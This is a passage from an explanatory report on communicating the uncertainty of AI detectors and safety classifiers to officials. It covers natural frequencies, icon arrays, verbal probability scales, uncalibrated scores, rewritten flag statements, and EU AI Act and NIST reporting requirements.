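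Percentages are also easier to apply to a group of a different size. In *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that when the question concerned a group of a different size from the one in the data, people did better if they could answer with a probability. A legislator who knows that 9 of 108 flags were right in a test, and who expects 40,000 flags a year, needs the 8% to estimate how many of those will be right. Percentages also make it easier to compare this detector with one that was right about 14 of 230 flags (6%). "9 of the 108 flagged messages (8%) were harmful" serves both purposes.

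Training can help staff who handle such numbers regularly. Fenwick and colleagues describe a one-hour class in which some medical students learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies and others learned Bayes' formula. Almost none could solve the problems beforehand. Two months later, 47% of those taught natural frequencies could, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. Such a class would be worthwhile for a university's misconduct officers, but could hardly be given to everyone who reads a newspaper article about a detector.

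### Icon arrays and other pictures

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, each representing one case. For the detector, it could show the 108 flagged messages as dots, with 9 of them dark. Trials have also used other pictures, including tree diagrams, which split a group into branches, and unit squares, which divide a square into areas proportional to the numbers.

Taken together, pictures help about as much as natural frequencies do. According to Fenwick and colleagues, the 2017 meta-analysis found that adding a picture raises the share of correct answers from 4% to 26% for problems stated in percentages and from 24% to 47% for those stated in natural frequencies. These figures combine several kinds of picture, so they don't show how much an icon array would add.

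Researchers disagree about why pictures work. Some argue that people evolved to learn from cases they had met, so pictures of separate, countable things are the easiest to reason with. Others argue that pictures work by showing when one group is part of another, and that countable symbols are unnecessary. In two experiments that Fenwick and colleagues review, more realistic symbols did not help. Pictures improved reasoning only when they clarified a relation the text had left unclear. Plain dots should therefore work as well as human figures, if the reader can see that the 9 harmful messages are among the 108 flagged ones.

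Even children can use icon arrays. In *Do children have Bayesian intuitions?*, Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021) tested second and fourth graders. Most of the fourth graders found the exact answer, as did most of the children with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with numbers.

Among adults, though, the people who most need help don't always gain the most. Chapman and Liu found that natural frequencies mainly helped college students who were already good with numbers. Fenwick and colleagues describe a trial in which 515 law and medical students took short computer courses in this kind of reasoning, most of which used diagrams. All the courses worked, but students who had done well in mathematics learned more. One diagram, a tree that readers can follow from either end, helped students at all levels, while unit squares were more demanding.

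An accurate picture can still mislead, depending on which group it shows. A picture of only the 108 flagged messages shows readers that most flags are wrong, but a picture of all 1,000 messages that colours only the 9 correct flags makes the 99 false flags look like all the other harmless messages. Very rare harms are hard to draw. If one message in 370,000 is harmful, an icon array with a single dark dot would need 370,000 dots. Drawing only 100 dots and darkening one would exaggerate the risk 3,700-fold.

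People may also prefer a picture that draws their attention away from the uncertainty. In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) showed five clinicians at a children's hospital three sketches of a patient's predicted risk of cardiac arrest. The model's uncertainty appeared as a cloud around the prediction, as marks of different sizes or as fading colours. All five liked the cloud best at first, but it mainly led them to talk about the risk alone. The marks of different sizes, which two of them found unintuitive, led all five to discuss how the risk and the uncertainty were related. The fading colours reminded them of a faulty monitor, and they distrusted the prediction.

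Five interviews are too few to establish which sketch is best, but they are a good reason not to choose a display by asking people which one they like. The clinicians also cared more about the source of the uncertainty than its size, and wanted to know, for instance, whether a sensor had fallen off the patient. Similarly, a teacher might find "this essay is too short for a reliable result" more useful than a wide band around a score.

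Combining formats does not guarantee that everyone understands. Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, looked at feedback on an online tool that predicts the success of fertility treatment. The tool gives a percentage, restates it as the number of couples out of 100 who would have a baby, and adds a graph. Of the 37 patients who left feedback, 24% said they did not understand their results. These patients chose to leave feedback, so other users may have understood better or worse. The most common question was whether the prediction still applied to someone with a characteristic the tool hadn't asked about, which a change of format cannot answer.

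### Ranges and trust

An organisation may worry that people will stop trusting it if it admits that a number is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this fear, including a preregistered replication. Some people read a figure alone, and others read it with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

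*Paper Summary*, by the research group AI Impacts, concludes that numerical ranges made people less confident in the figure but did not make them lose trust in its source. The lower confidence is desirable because the figure is uncertain. The small losses of trust that van der Bles and colleagues observed came mostly from the verbal statements. A reader who learns only that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" can't tell whether it might be off by one percent or by half.

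*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics. The first study included 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure only slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in the source. The finding seems to hold even for a subject that people were anxious and divided about.

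For a developer that reports the share of unsafe answers in a test, "4%, probably between 2% and 7%" is thus better than "about 4%, although this is uncertain". But the range has to allow for the LLM judge's mistakes as well as the limited number of answers. The experiments measured trust, and people may trust a range that is much too narrow as readily as a correct one.

Whoever writes a report must also choose how wide a range to show. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the stage of a patient's breast cancer and gives a range meant to contain the truth 95% of the time. For many healthy patients, that range would include early-stage cancer. Doctors might then decide the model is too imprecise to be useful and always override it. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a narrower range, containing the middle half of the predictions, might work better for this task, but it would miss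 the truth about half the time, and the writer would have to make that clear.

### Words, and words with numbers

Officials often prefer words such as "likely" to percentages, but people disagree about what the words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, tries to solve this with a fixed scale. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

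Readers may not interpret probability words according to a published scale. David Budescu and his colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. People's answers were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the scale specifies, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. When the sentences included the numerical range next to the word, people's answers came closer to the official meaning. Writers can make this improvement by adding only a few characters, as in "very likely (90 to 100%)".

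Forensic scientists also use verbal scales, but their terms describe how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim, rather than how probable an event is, as the climate panel's terms do. A common British scale is based on the likelihood ratio, which for a detector's flag is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Ratios up to 10 count as "weak or limited" support and ratios from 10 to 100 as "moderate" support.

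If a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, its likelihood ratio is 90, so each flag gives moderate support to the claim that the item is harmful. The wording stays the same whatever the base rate, although the base rate largely determines how often a flag is right. A decision maker who hears "moderate support" therefore still doesn't know how likely the item is to be harmful.

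The forensic words can also produce the weak evidence effect, in which people take weak support for a claim as evidence against it. In the experiment by Martire's group, this happened much less often when people saw numbers. The climate and forensic trials therefore both favour printing numbers with the words when reliable numbers are available.

### Language models that choose the words

Organisations increasingly have language models draft their summaries, so a model may turn 0.87 into "likely". In a test, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models 100 estimates of each probability, on subjects including floods, cancer and restaurants, and then had them choose phrases for likelihood and certainty.

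The strongest model, GPT-5.4, did well on likelihood. The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether they used stronger words for higher probabilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the next best, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 also chose the same word every time it saw the same prediction, and the topic hardly affected its choices. Compared with published scales, including the climate panel's, GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 percentage points on average, while most of the other models' were off by 24 to 41 points.

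GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 for describing certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. Most of the models' answers were "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the data. A different measure of the estimates' spread raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

This part of the test may have been unfair. Even in the most uncertain predictions, the estimates typically differed from their average by only about 7 percentage points. A sensible person might call all of these predictions fairly certain, but a model could score well only by using most of the scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Each model also saw one prediction at a time, so it had no information about which ones the researchers considered the least certain. The result shows that "somewhat certain" in a model's summary carries little information, but not that the model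 misinterpreted the data.

An organisation can avoid the problem by fixing the scale in advance and using ordinary software to look up the word for each number. The language model can then write the rest of the summary, with the number printed beside the word. But even an accurate translation like GPT-5.4's doesn't correct the score itself, so if a classifier's 0.87 is far too high, "likely" will also be wrong.

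### From known risks to raw scores

In nearly all of this research, the number that people had to understand was correct. The mammography problems state the test's error rates, and the climate panel's words stand for probabilities that experts have assessed. A raw score from an uncalibrated classifier does not correspond to a known probability. Bhatt and colleagues point out that uncalibrated estimates give people false information, so they treat calibration as a prerequisite for communicating uncertainty.

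A clearer format can make an uncalibrated score more misleading. If a classifier was calibrated on data that was half harmful but is used where only 1 message in 100 is harmful, a score of 0.8 means a probability of about 4%. Writing that score as "80 out of 100 messages like this one are harmful" would wrongly suggest that someone had counted them. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, the score would be labeled "likely" when the correct term is "very unlikely". An icon array with 80 dark dots out of 100 would probably be the most convincing format, though no one appears to have tested this.

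The findings on natural frequencies should also apply to classifiers wherever there are real counts. If people have checked 108 flagged messages and found 9 harmful ones, the arithmetic is the same as for 108 positive mammograms, and the same things are likely to make it easier or harder for readers. Pictures of those counts should also help. The advice to print numbers beside words should still hold, because it concerns how people read the words, not where the probability came from.

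The findings on trust are less certain to apply, because the experiments mainly used public statistics and scientific figures, and people may respond differently to a range from a company that sells the detector. A customer might take a wide range as a sign of honesty or of a poor product. Researchers could easily test this by giving several groups the same range and telling each group that it came from a different source.

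Researchers also know little about how to explain two kinds of uncertainty at once. Sivaprasad and Reiter describe a simple heart disease model that was correct for 92% of the people in a test. It predicted a low risk for two groups of patients, based on 1,519 records for one group and only 19 for the other. The 92% accuracy figure is the same for both groups, but a patient in the second has much less reason to rely on the prediction. Sivaprasad and Reiter found no research on wording that conveys both a model's overall accuracy and its confidence in a single case. A teacher faces the same problem with a detector that is accurate overall but was trained on few essays like the one it flagged.

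These trials also don't show whether people can disregard a percentage after learning that it isn't a probability. In Li and colleagues' study, people who were warned that an AI was overconfident rejected more of its correct answers, so a warning can change behaviour without improving decisions. Most studies of counts and pictures measured only whether people could find the right number. A useful trial would give teachers or moderators real flagged items whose correct labels the researchers know, vary how the score is presented, and count wrong accusations and missed cases.

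## How to report a score that cannot be calibrated

Changing how a score is presented cannot turn it into a measured probability. Measuring one requires labelled items from the setting where the official has to act, and sometimes there are none because the messages are private, the detector is new to the service or the decision is due tomorrow. The report's writer can then leave the number out, describe how the detector performed elsewhere, or combine those results with a rough estimate of how common the harm is.

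### Withholding the score

Turnitin does not show teachers the scores it considers least reliable. If its detector marks between 1 and 19% of a document's text as AI-written, the teacher sees an asterisk instead of a number, and no highlighted passages. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report*, the company found more false positives in this range during testing.

When Turnitin introduced the asterisk in May 2023, it was a warning shown beside the score (THE Journal, *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks*, 2023). Reports from before July 8, 2024 may still show a low score. Just under a tenth of the 38.5 million submissions in the detector's first six weeks scored 20% or more, so under today's rule over nine in ten would show either a zero or an asterisk.

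A company that withholds scores this way needs tests that show where its detector makes most of its mistakes, but it doesn't need to know the base rate at each school. The drawback is that a teacher who sees an asterisk knows the detector found something but can't look at the passage, and a pasted paragraph gets the same symbol as a false alarm. Teachers may also assume that any score they can see has passed a check. Turnitin's guide claims only that low scores are less reliable than high ones, and doesn't give an error rate for a score of 20% or 60%.

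A developer can also refuse to score certain kinds of input. Turnitin produces no report for a file with fewer than 300 words of prose, and it warns that its detector is unreliable on poetry, scripts, code and bullet points. Such a rule needs no labels from the school because it depends only on which texts the developer has tested, but it covers only the kinds of input that someone thought to exclude in advance.

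### Referring the item to a person

When a score is doubtful, a service can report "no verdict" and pass the item to a reviewer. The official then knows that the software has not settled the matter. Review takes staff time, and reviewers need additional information, such as the rest of the conversation. If a service refers 1% of a million daily messages and each review takes a minute, it needs about 21 reviewers working eight-hour days.

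Referral misses the errors that the detector makes with high confidence. In the Safety-Flag tests, a quarter of the verdicts in OLMo's most confident half were wrong. The service must also decide what happens to a message while it waits for review. If the message stays up for three days, "no verdict" has the same effect as "harmless" during that time.

### Categories and test results

GPTZero adds a confidence category to its percentage. Adam explains in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores* that the company set the "high" category so that on average fewer than 1% of these verdicts were wrong on a varied internal set of documents. Adam adds that the error rate may be slightly higher for some kinds of text, and advises against punishing anyone because of a single scan.

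A category is easier to use than a score of 79% if it is reported with its measured error rate. GPTZero's page for programmers gives an error rate of under 2% for "highly confident" verdicts, and 2% is twice Adam's limit. A GPTZero help page defines high certainty differently, as a sign that the training data contained texts similar in tone, style and format. That helps a teacher judge whether the detector's test results apply to the essay, but it is not an error rate. A teacher who sees only the word "high" can't tell which definition applies.

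The error rate of a category also changes with the base rate, as precision does, so a rate from a company's test may not hold in a class where AI-written essays are rarer. Reporting false alarms and misses separately avoids this problem. Suppose the maker of a grooming detector tested it in March 2026 on 1,000 grooming messages and 10,000 ordinary ones, all in English and from one games platform. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector flagged 800 of the grooming messages and 100 of the ordinary ones, so it missed 20% of the grooming messages and raised false alarms on 1% of the ordinary ones.

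These figures remain true as a record of that test, and the date and source help a reader judge whether they apply elsewhere. A vendor should provide at least these figures. But they may be very inaccurate for other languages or platforms, and they don't measure how likely this flag is to be right, which is what the official wants to know.

### A range of possible precision

The writer needs a base rate to calculate precision from error rates. If the base rate is unknown, the writer can calculate precision for several plausible values. The false-positive rate is also uncertain in a new setting, so the table varies both rates. It assumes that the grooming detector still catches 80% of grooming messages.

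| Share of messages that are grooming | Precision if 0.3% of ordinary messages are flagged | If 1% are flagged | If 3% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 7% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 73% | 45% | 21% |

The table runs from 0.3% to 73%, which is too wide to be much use. The last row assumes that one message in a hundred is grooming. If the official can rule that out as implausible for an ordinary service, the highest figure left is 21%. The writer has to say where the limits on the base rate came from, because a vendor could make its product look good by including an unrealistically high base rate, and an opponent could make it look bad by including an unrealistically low one.

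The report can also give the base rate at which a flag is as likely to be right as wrong:

break-even base rate = false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + sensitivity)

For this detector, that is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.80), or about 1 in 81. An official who can't estimate how common grooming is may still be sure that it occurs in far fewer than 1 in 81 messages, and can then conclude that most flags are false alarms.

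### Likelihood ratios

Forensic experts often leave the base rate to the court and report a likelihood ratio. For a flag from the grooming detector, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.01, so a flag is 80 times as common among grooming messages as among ordinary ones. Anyone with other evidence can combine it with the ratio. If a child's complaint has led an investigator to put the chance of grooming at 10%, a flag raises it to about 90%. If the investigator knows only that 1 message in 10,000 is grooming, the same flag raises the chance to 0.8%.

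The calculation is correct only if the complaint and the flag are separate pieces of evidence. If the child complained about the same sentence that triggered the detector, the investigator would partly be counting that sentence twice.

A ratio based on all flagged messages can also overstate the evidence from one message. The flagged messages include many with scores of 0.99, which are probably stronger evidence than a score of 0.87. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 grooming messages in the test and 25 of the 10,000 ordinary ones scored between 0.85 and 0.90. The ratio for a score in that range is 5% divided by 0.25%, or 20. With so few messages, the true ratio could easily be from 12 to 32.

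The ratio comes from counts, so it doesn't require calibrated scores. It does require labelled test data, and it is wrong if either kind of message looks different in the new setting. Its biggest weakness is that lay readers often misunderstand it, even after an explanation. It is better to give the ratio to an analyst who will combine it with other evidence, and to give the official the result.

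### Grades relative to a reference system

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades whole chatbots by comparing them with a reference. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot hazardous requests and uses a combination of safety evaluator models to count the answers that break the benchmark's rules. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the reference as a composite of the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that scored safest on the test.

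| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | below 0.1%, whatever the reference |

Peter Mattson of MLCommons told AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that the aim was a grade "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". An official can use it to compare products without knowing what a 2% violation rate means. But "Good" means only that a chatbot is about as safe as two small models. If later reference models are safer, a chatbot could drop to "Fair" without having changed, so the grade needs a date and a version number. The first version also covered only single requests in English.

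Comparing a chatbot with a reference cancels the effect of some evaluator errors but not others. Suppose 2% of the reference's answers and 0.5% of the chatbot's answers break the rules, giving a ratio of 0.25 and a grade of "Very Good". An evaluator that misses 30% of violations and makes no false flags would count 1.4% and 0.35%, so the ratio would stay the same. An evaluator that catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers would count about 2.8% and 1.4%, raising the ratio to 0.52 and lowering the grade to "Good". With that evaluator, even a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to break the rules 1% of the time and could not be "Excellent" unless someone corrected the counts.

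For a single message, the equivalent is a rank, such as "this message scored higher than 998 of the last 1,000 on this service". A rank needs no labels and helps a moderator decide what to read first. It can't show that a message is harmful, because two of any 1,000 messages would rank this high even on a service with no grooming.

### Rewriting "an 87% chance of being grooming"

Suppose a service is about to tell an official, "The detector gives this message an 87% chance of being grooming." The service has no labelled messages of its own. It has the maker's test from March 2026 and believes that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of its messages are grooming. The left column of the next table, read from top to bottom, is a statement the service could send instead.

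| New wording | What the change adds |
|---|---|
| The detector flagged this message as possible grooming. | It replaces a probability that nobody measured with something that happened. |
| Grooming is rare on this service, so probably fewer than 1 in 5 flagged messages are grooming. | It answers the official's question as far as the evidence allows. |
| This estimate relies on the maker's test of March 2026, which used English messages from a games platform. | The official can see how old the evidence is and whether it concerns similar messages. |
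| Nobody has checked the detector on this service. | It explains why the estimate is so rough. |
| A trained reviewer should read the whole conversation before anyone acts against the sender. | It connects the flag to a decision. |

The figure of 1 in 5 is an upper limit, rounded from the 21% in the table of precisions. The 21% assumes the highest base rate that the service considers plausible and a false-positive rate less than a third of the one in the test. An exact-looking "7%" would depend on the maker's error rate being right for this service, though it would be easier to quote. It is safer to say that most flags are wrong. If 1 message in 1,000 is grooming, that is true unless the service's false-positive rate is below 0.08%, less than a twelfth of the rate in the test.

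The statement leaves out the 87% because, even with a note that it isn't a probability, the official would likely remember the number and forget the note. The reviewer's software can still use the raw score to sort messages, and the test counts and likelihood ratio can go in an appendix for an analyst.

### Rewriting a headline flag rate

Suppose a safety report on a chatbot includes the sentence "4% of the model's answers were unsafe." An evaluator flagged 80 of 2,000 answers, and nobody checked its verdicts. In earlier tests, the evaluator had caught between 70% and 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged between 1% and 3% of safe ones.

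Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with each combination of these limits gives true rates from 1.1% to 4.3%. Allowing for chance in a sample of 2,000 widens the range to between 0.2% and 5.6%. The report could then read:

> An AI evaluator flagged 80 of the model's 2,000 answers (4%) as unsafe. Nobody has checked these verdicts. Judging by the evaluator's mistakes in earlier tests, the true share of unsafe answers to requests like these could be anywhere from almost 0% to about 6%. The testers wrote the requests to provoke unsafe answers, so the share in ordinary use is probably lower.

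The first sentence makes clear that the 4% is a count of flags, and the second shows that it is unconfirmed. The range should stop an official from preferring this model to one with a 5% flag rate. The last sentence keeps readers from mistakenly multiplying 4% by the number of users.

Developers who report a rate like this without labels could often have collected them. Here, the developer has all 80 flagged answers, and a few people could read them in a day. If they confirmed 50 of them, the report could give 2.5% as the minimum rate for the answers in this test. A fuller correction also needs labels for answers that the evaluator passed. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten labelled answers of each kind, and using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

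### Objections

Critics argue that categories throw away information and give different labels to nearly identical scores. A chatbot with 1.49 times the reference's violations is "Good", and one with 1.51 times is "Fair". Chance alone can move a chatbot across that line. If the true ratio is 1.5 and the test finds about 60 violations, another test of the same size could easily find 45 or 75.

Deciding whether to suspend a user or buy a product requires a cutoff. If a report gives only a percentage, each reader has to choose their own, and a difference of a few points between uncalibrated scores may mean nothing. Categories do the least harm if their boundaries match the decisions people have to make and the report marks results that are close to a boundary. Staff who sort a queue should still have the raw scores, because categories remove information they use.

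People also overlook disclaimers. Most news coverage of OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations left out the footnote about false positives. People who notice a warning may overcorrect, as Li and colleagues' participants did when they rejected more of an overconfident AI's good advice. Turnitin first put a warning next to its low scores and later removed the scores, which suggests it considered the warning insufficient.

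The rewritten statements therefore put the main qualification in the same sentence as the number, so a journalist who copies "probably fewer than 1 in 5 flagged messages are grooming" also copies the qualification. This should work better than a footnote, but nobody appears to have tested whether people keep the qualification when they quote such sentences.

Officials often ask for a single number, and sometimes they can have one, such as "fewer than 1 in 5" or the break-even rate of 1 in 81. A range is also enough for a decision if all of it lies on one side of the official's threshold. The detector's precision on this service is probably between 0.3% and 21%, so if the service requires a 75% probability before it suspends someone, it can never suspend them on a flag alone. If missing a case of grooming is a thousand times as bad as wasting a minute of a reviewer's time, the threshold for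 a review is 0.1%, so every flag is worth reviewing. If the range included the threshold, a single number would hide that the evidence isn't enough to decide.

The hardest objection to answer is that opponents will exploit candid reporting. Vanderbilt University used Turnitin's own false-positive rate to justify disabling the company's detector. A campaigner against scanning could quote "fewer than 1 in 5" and leave out the human review. A vendor that publishes its error rates may also lose a sale to one that advertises 99% accuracy.

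Secrecy can harm an organisation too. Vanderbilt also objected to how little Turnitin had explained, and US regulators acted against Workado over its accuracy claim. An organisation can partly protect itself by publishing a detector's benefits with its errors, for instance that it caught 80% of the grooming messages in its test. In the experiments on numerical ranges, admitting uncertainty reduced trust in the source only slightly or not at all. But no opponent was attacking the source, so the experiments can't show how admitting uncertainty would affect trust in a political campaign or a courtroom.

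Publishing details can also help attackers. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) acknowledge this risk and expect public documents to be less complete than those for regulators. A grooming detector's overall miss rate gives an offender little help, but a list of the phrases it misses would help a lot, so the list belongs in the version for the regulator.

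### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of "high-risk" systems under the EU's AI Act to declare the "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. The Commission's *Article 13*, as amended in July 2026, also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must include the system's performance on specific groups of people. Where applicable, they must give the organisation using the system enough information to interpret its output.

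Neither article mentions calibration or specifies which metric to use. The vendor of the detector that is 90% accurate but wrong in more than nine flags out of ten could declare 90% as its accuracy, by the textbook definition, and argue that it had complied. A buyer would have a better case under the duty to make the output interpretable, because a screen that shows an uncalibrated score as "87% chance of grooming" arguably breaches it. Providers should also avoid "misunderstandings or misleading statements" when they communicate performance metrics, according to one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but don't create duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

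It is not yet settled how regulators will interpret the two articles. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the think tank CERRE, treated this as an open question, and the Commission still has to encourage the development of methods for measuring accuracy.

The duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets these dates:

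| High-risk systems | Articles 13 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as the administration of justice | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A court could therefore keep using an older detector without a declared accuracy until then. The duty to declare accuracy does not apply to detectors outside the high-risk categories, probably including many ordinary moderation filters. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a judge or a flagged student may never see them.

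### NIST and the international network

NIST's guidance is voluntary, so it can't require anyone to report calibration. In January 2026 the agency released a draft for technical staff, with a section on analysing and reporting results, and invited comments until March 31 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), that section recommends analysing statistical uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims.

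The Princeton researchers objected that the draft did not ask evaluators to record an AI agent's confidence and compare it with the agent's results, and they wanted calibration measures added. Their request concerns the model under test rather than the evaluator that grades it, but one of their findings applies to both. Some answer keys in a customer-service benchmark were wrong, so agents that had solved a task looked overconfident. When the researchers used only verified tasks, the scores for predicting success, which include calibration, improved for almost every agent. A rule requiring vendors to publish calibration figures would therefore also need to cover label quality.

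In February, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The report on the 2,000 chatbot answers needs the same distinction, because the 4% figure is less certain for answers to "requests like these" than for the 2,000 answers themselves.

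In their July draft, Amironesei and Dunietz ask for public documents that are plain, correct and up to date. The draft covers datasets and models but not whole AI systems, and it leaves out the guardrail classifiers that developers attach to a model. NIST invited comments on whether to include them. An August draft, announced in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals.

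The most direct advice on calibration is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends that evaluators compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample and check "the bias and calibration of the grader". But it is mainly about tests of what models can do, and it excludes tests of whether they refuse harmful requests, tests of how they tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. An official who wants to know how well a detector or safety evaluator is calibrated will have to ask for the figure, preferably before signing the contract.
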